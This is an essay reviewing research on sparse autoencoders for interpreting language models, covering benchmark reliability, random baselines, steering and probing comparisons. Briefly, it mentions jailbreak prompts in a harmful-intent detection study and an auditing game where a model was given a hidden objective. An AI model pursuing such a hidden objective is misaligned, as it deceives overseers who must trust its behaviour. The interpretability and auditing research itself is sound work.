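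A loading or scaling error is a plausible explanation. He et al. rescaled the activations to a standard length during training, then adjusted the SAE's weights to accept the original activations. If someone applies the scaling twice or leaves it out, the activations no longer match the threshold, and far too many latents may fire. The same column has a score of −0.727 for spurious correlation removal (SCR). This test starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when predicting a person's profession, and deletes the latents most associated with that attribute. A negative score means the deletion made the classifier worse at its real task. Until someone reruns the evaluation, the Llama column is not good evidence about Llama Scope.

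Two other entries need checking. The table gives a Pythia SAE a score of −1 for KL divergence, which measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. If the scale runs from 0 for deleting the activation to 1 for perfect reconstruction, −1 means the SAE did twice as much damage as deleting the activation. The −1 could also be a placeholder for a missing value. At L0 values of 22 and 41, full absorption is higher than mean absorption, although one would expect mean absorption to be at least as high because it includes partial cases. Differences in how the two measures detect absorption might explain this.

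Raw reconstruction errors can't be compared across models, even if the table's entries are correct. If one model's activations are ten times as long as another's, the same relative error gives a squared error 100 times as large. Gemma-2-2B activations also have 2,304 dimensions, while Llama-3.1-8B activations have 4,096. Finally, the Gemma SAEs in the table reconstruct the residual stream, while the Llama SAE reconstructs attention output (the "A" in its name).

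### Whether the benchmarks can rank SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most researchers were judging new designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds and found that this measure could be misleading. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight metrics, including absorption and RAVEL, and their lead grew with dictionary size.

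Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later tested six of its metrics and found that researchers shouldn't use two of them, SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). TPP measures whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves probes for related concepts intact.

The most direct evidence came from artificial data with known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and compared them with an ideal SAE that used the true features and their exact activations. On SCR at its standard setting, the ideal SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 latents instead of 10, SAEs that matched the true features more closely tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when the tests deleted 500 latents.

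Sparse probing did better. With one latent per probe, its rank correlation with the truth was 0.70 for single features. But with 16 latents, nearly all SAEs scored above 0.99, even though they differed considerably in how well they matched the true features. A newer version that uses 113 datasets was the most reliable metric in the study.

Small differences between SAEs are still hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 measurements showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than random variation. Four of those seven were reconstruction metrics. Repeating five-latent probing on the same SAE also changed the score enough to make differences below 0.012 between two single runs unreliable. The scores in the survey's probing row differ by at most 0.006, though probes that use every latent may be less noisy.

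Chanin's study couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL against artificial features because both need real language, and it left out the absorption metric because that metric diagnoses one specific fault. Most of the work also used a single language model. Chanin accepts that a metric could pass every check and still give wrong results for real models.

### Whether high scores mean real features

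Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction shows that an SAE has found the right features. They created 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and how many were typically active.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The 9% figure in the first version of the paper (February 2026) comes from this test. A later version adds that TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. The other designs failed at it despite explaining about two-thirds of the variance, with BatchTopK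 recovering only three of 3,200 features.

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial features occur independently, unlike those of a real model. They argue that correlations would only make the task harder. TopK also came first on a separate benchmark with correlated features, but they found no sign of a similar advantage on real activations.

On real activations, researchers can instead compare trained systems with random ones. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this by randomising the language model's weights. According to McCann's summary, automated interpretability gave similar scores to SAEs trained on random transformers and on trained ones. A random model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text it receives, so an SAE can find latents that fire on particular words and are easy to describe. The paper has circulated both as *Sparse autoencoders can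 interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which presents the result as something SAEs can do, and as *Automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained and random transformers*, which presents it as a failure of the metrics.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead. A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. A frozen encoder does the same for the pattern each latent responds to. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. The rest of the SAE trains normally. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

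| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, because no single baseline comes close on every metric. Their abstract takes the probing score from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. Across all the models and layers they tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

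The soft-frozen SAE also has considerable room to learn, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Tightening the limit to 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to such a feature, but it lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score only to 0.64. Most of the performance on these two tests therefore doesn't depend on the extra room to learn.

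Some of the causal editing results may be close because the test is weak. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The RAVEL score averages how well an edit changes the target and how well it preserves everything else, so an SAE that changes nothing can score about 0.5.

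Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training the three frozen baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

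## What the features are used for, and whether simpler methods do better

An SAE can be useful even if nobody can confirm that its latents match the model's real features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* covers three kinds of application: analysing a model's behaviour, steering it and training it. Most of the examples show that an SAE can do a task. But an SAE takes far more resources to set up than a linear probe or a prompt, so it also matters whether it does the task better than they do.

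### Analysis, steering and training

The survey's clearest example of behaviour analysis concerns hallucination, in which a model's output contains made-up facts. Javier Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs to find a direction inside the model that distinguishes entities it can recall facts about from those it can't, such as a famous athlete and an invented one. According to Shu and colleagues, chat models usually rely on this direction when they decline to answer rather than guess. A researcher investigating a made-up answer can therefore check whether this direction marked the name as familiar.

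Steering changes a model's output by editing its activations as it runs. With an SAE, the steps are:

1. Choose a latent whose description matches the desired effect.
2. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by a chosen strength.
3. Add the result to the activation at each token, in the layer the SAE was trained on.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual.

If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 5 and the activation is (1, 0), the edited activation is (4, 4). Some researchers instead clamp the latent, fixing its activation at a value *c*. If the latent's current activation is *h* and its direction is *d*, clamping adds (*c* − *h*)*d* to the original activation. Adding this to the SAE's reconstruction would be a mistake, because reconstruction error, rather than the edit, might then change the output.

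Shu and colleagues illustrate steering with the example of a model asked to write an angry review of a phone called the "Apple 52 Pro Max". Steering with a happiness feature produces a glowing review instead, and steering with a feature for facts produces a reply that the phone doesn't exist.

Jihoon Tack and colleagues used SAE concepts during pretraining. They selected the concepts that most influenced a model's output and added the corresponding vectors to the hidden states of the model they were training, which also learned to predict the next token as usual. Shu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted tokens better and were more robust. This is evidence that SAE concepts are a useful training signal, but it doesn't explain how an existing model works.

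### The steering benchmark and its rebuttal

Shu and colleagues concede in their June 2025 appendix on probes that SAEs do worse than simpler methods at both detecting concepts and steering. They write that the field has "a long way" to go before SAEs reliably outperform those methods, but they don't include this problem among the research challenges listed in their conclusion. They base their assessment on two studies from January and February 2025, both released before the survey's first version.

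*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each should have had a matching latent. The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate.

For detection, each method scored about 72 new texts per concept. Some were deliberately confusing because they used a related word in a different sense. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one that doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5.

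For steering, the models answered ordinary instructions while the researchers used each method to introduce the concept. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. These are the averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

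| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

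Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of its deficit therefore came from poor descriptions of the latents rather than missing information. But this method requires the labels that SAEs are supposed to make unnecessary, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Steering didn't improve, so the best latent for detecting a concept may not be good for producing it.

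Shu and colleagues count difference-in-means as a linear probe and describe probing as a way to find vectors that both detect and influence concepts. In the table, however, the ordinary linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAE. SAEs trail linear probes at detection, while the methods that beat them by a wide margin at steering were mainly prompting and finetuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs because it used badly labelled latents. They relabelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post by topic. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They excluded rare tags and latents that showed little sign of affecting the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

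Steering Gemma-2-9B with labels from several of the forums came close to the benchmark's LoRA score of about 0.6 for that model. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead picked 100 latents at random and used the existing descriptions, their results were largely consistent with the original low scores. The two studies therefore agree about typical latents but differ over what careful selection can achieve.

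Even in the rebuttal, prompting did better than steering with the selected latents, and selecting them requires labelled data. Keeping only the best matches shows that some latents steer well, but a user may not find a good latent for a particular concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

They also didn't rerun LoRA on the new labels. Prompting scored higher on these labels than on the original ones, possibly because simple tags such as "baseball" are easier to work with, so LoRA might have scored higher too. They say the original benchmark used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so tuning the strength for each latent can't account for much of the improvement.

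Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage, more useful in research than in products, and their examples support this. When a "China" latent was clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. When an "alcohol" latent was clamped, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, an answer that scored 1.5 out of 2.

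### Probes on 113 datasets

In the February study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which SAEs ought to help with detection. A probe that uses a few meaningful latents has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns, so it might be less affected by poor training data. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B. The difficult conditions included as few as two training examples, classes split as unevenly as 5% to 95%, up to half the labels flipped at random, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

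Anyone who trains many SAE probes can make SAEs look good by reporting whichever did best on the test data. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses among five ordinary methods using separate validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's choices did better on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce data or unequal classes, the practitioner chose SAE probes more often, for up to 40 tasks, but there was still no meaningful average gain. For flipped labels and changed texts, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

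A latent's description can be reasonable and still mislead. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts. When the researchers translated the texts into French, it scored 0.64, because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

These results conflict with an earlier report from Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline could explain the difference. Their own SAE probes, which used only the last token, beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest activation across all tokens raised this to 19.6%. When they let the ordinary probes combine information across tokens too, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

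SAEs did have one notable success. A latent that fired on ungrammatical text led the researchers to sentences that a well-known dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. They trained probes on harmful prompts that included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. The main test used datasets and jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

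Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, partly because of this experiment. Its other reasons included the two studies above, a negative result on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and the scarcity of convincing successes elsewhere. It kept using SAEs to investigate unexpected behaviour and debug datasets. SAEs had already revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that a probe could have exploited. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that fixing these differences may have helped the linear probes, making the comparison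 slightly unfair to SAEs.

Shu and colleagues don't cite this report in their June text. They also present the unlearning study, by Eoin Farrell and colleagues, as a success with fewer side effects than existing techniques, but Kantamneni and colleagues say it found SAEs less effective than the baselines.

Samuel Marks, whose work on sparse feature circuits uses SAEs, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers benefit from relying on a few understandable concepts, a question about interpretability in general. A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

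Marks's objection is a good reply to the results for probes with few latents, but it doesn't explain another of the team's findings. A linear probe using the SAE's whole reconstruction also did significantly worse on new prompts than one using the original activations. The first probe wasn't limited to a few latents, so the more likely explanation is that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

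### Discovering concepts nobody specified

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept the negative results but argue that they come from tasks that don't suit SAEs. In detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher specifies a concept in advance and can design a method for it. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

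The main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

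Mistakes also do less harm in this kind of work. A latent that misses half of all protest headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still give researchers the idea that protests matter. They could then label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE.

Peng and colleagues also cite Jack Lindsey and others, who used transcoders to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point.

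An auditing game that Marks worked on tests the argument in a harder setting. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked auditors to uncover it without knowing what concept to look for. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning and doesn't need an SAE, was a good baseline. Marks thinks this shows that training data is easier to understand without interpretability methods than researchers had realised.

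SAEs therefore don't necessarily have an advantage on discovery tasks. But the comment is weak evidence against Peng and colleagues, because a baseline can be good without beating SAEs, and an outside auditor may not have the training data to search. The headline study is stronger evidence for their view because it compared several methods, although Rajiv Movva led that study and also co-led, with Kenny Peng, the paper defending SAEs.

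Marks also describes a use that doesn't quite fit either category, where researchers know the concept but have no labelled data that isolates it. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues took a profession classifier that relied on gender, like the one in the SCR test. They identified the gender-related latents from their meanings and removed them, without any data that separated gender from profession. Here too, a simple baseline, deleting gendered words, later turned out to work well. Marks accepts that this lowers confidence that the method will work on harder problems, but still thinks few other techniques could even attempt them.

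### Separating usefulness from explanation

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, which covers 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to studies that make different claims about SAEs. They distinguish four:

- Recoverability: the SAE finds the structure it was meant to find, such as the known features in artificial data.
- Semantic interpretability: a latent's description predicts when it fires or what it does, and distinguishes it from other latents.
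- Mechanistic faithfulness: an explanation identifies computations that the model really uses.
- Behavioural utility: the SAE helps with a particular task.

Success in using features for one purpose doesn't establish that they work for others. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues give a counterexample in which editing a direction changes a model's answer even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. The direction combines a part that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit uses the signal from the first part to activate the second, which creates a route to the output that the model wasn't using.

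This weakens Jørgensen and Hansen's suggestion, in the steering rebuttal, that successful steering could confirm the "ground truth" label of a latent. Steering shows what happens when someone forces the latent to be active, but the latent may play a different role when the model runs normally. Conversely, deleting a latent that the model uses may change nothing if another pathway can do the same job.

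Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A difference-in-means direction taken directly from the activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the SAE version scored 42.3. The direct method clearly worked better as tested, but the SAE itself may not account for the whole gap, because the two methods had different layers to choose from and the reported settings used layer 20 for the direct method and layer 25 for the SAE.

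Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and trying direct activation directions before using an SAE to control a model. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers can reuse one dictionary across many questions. To measure how much the dictionary itself contributes, they propose testing several SAEs with the same rules for selecting latents and the same control methods, and comparing them with direct methods that get as many labels and as much tuning.
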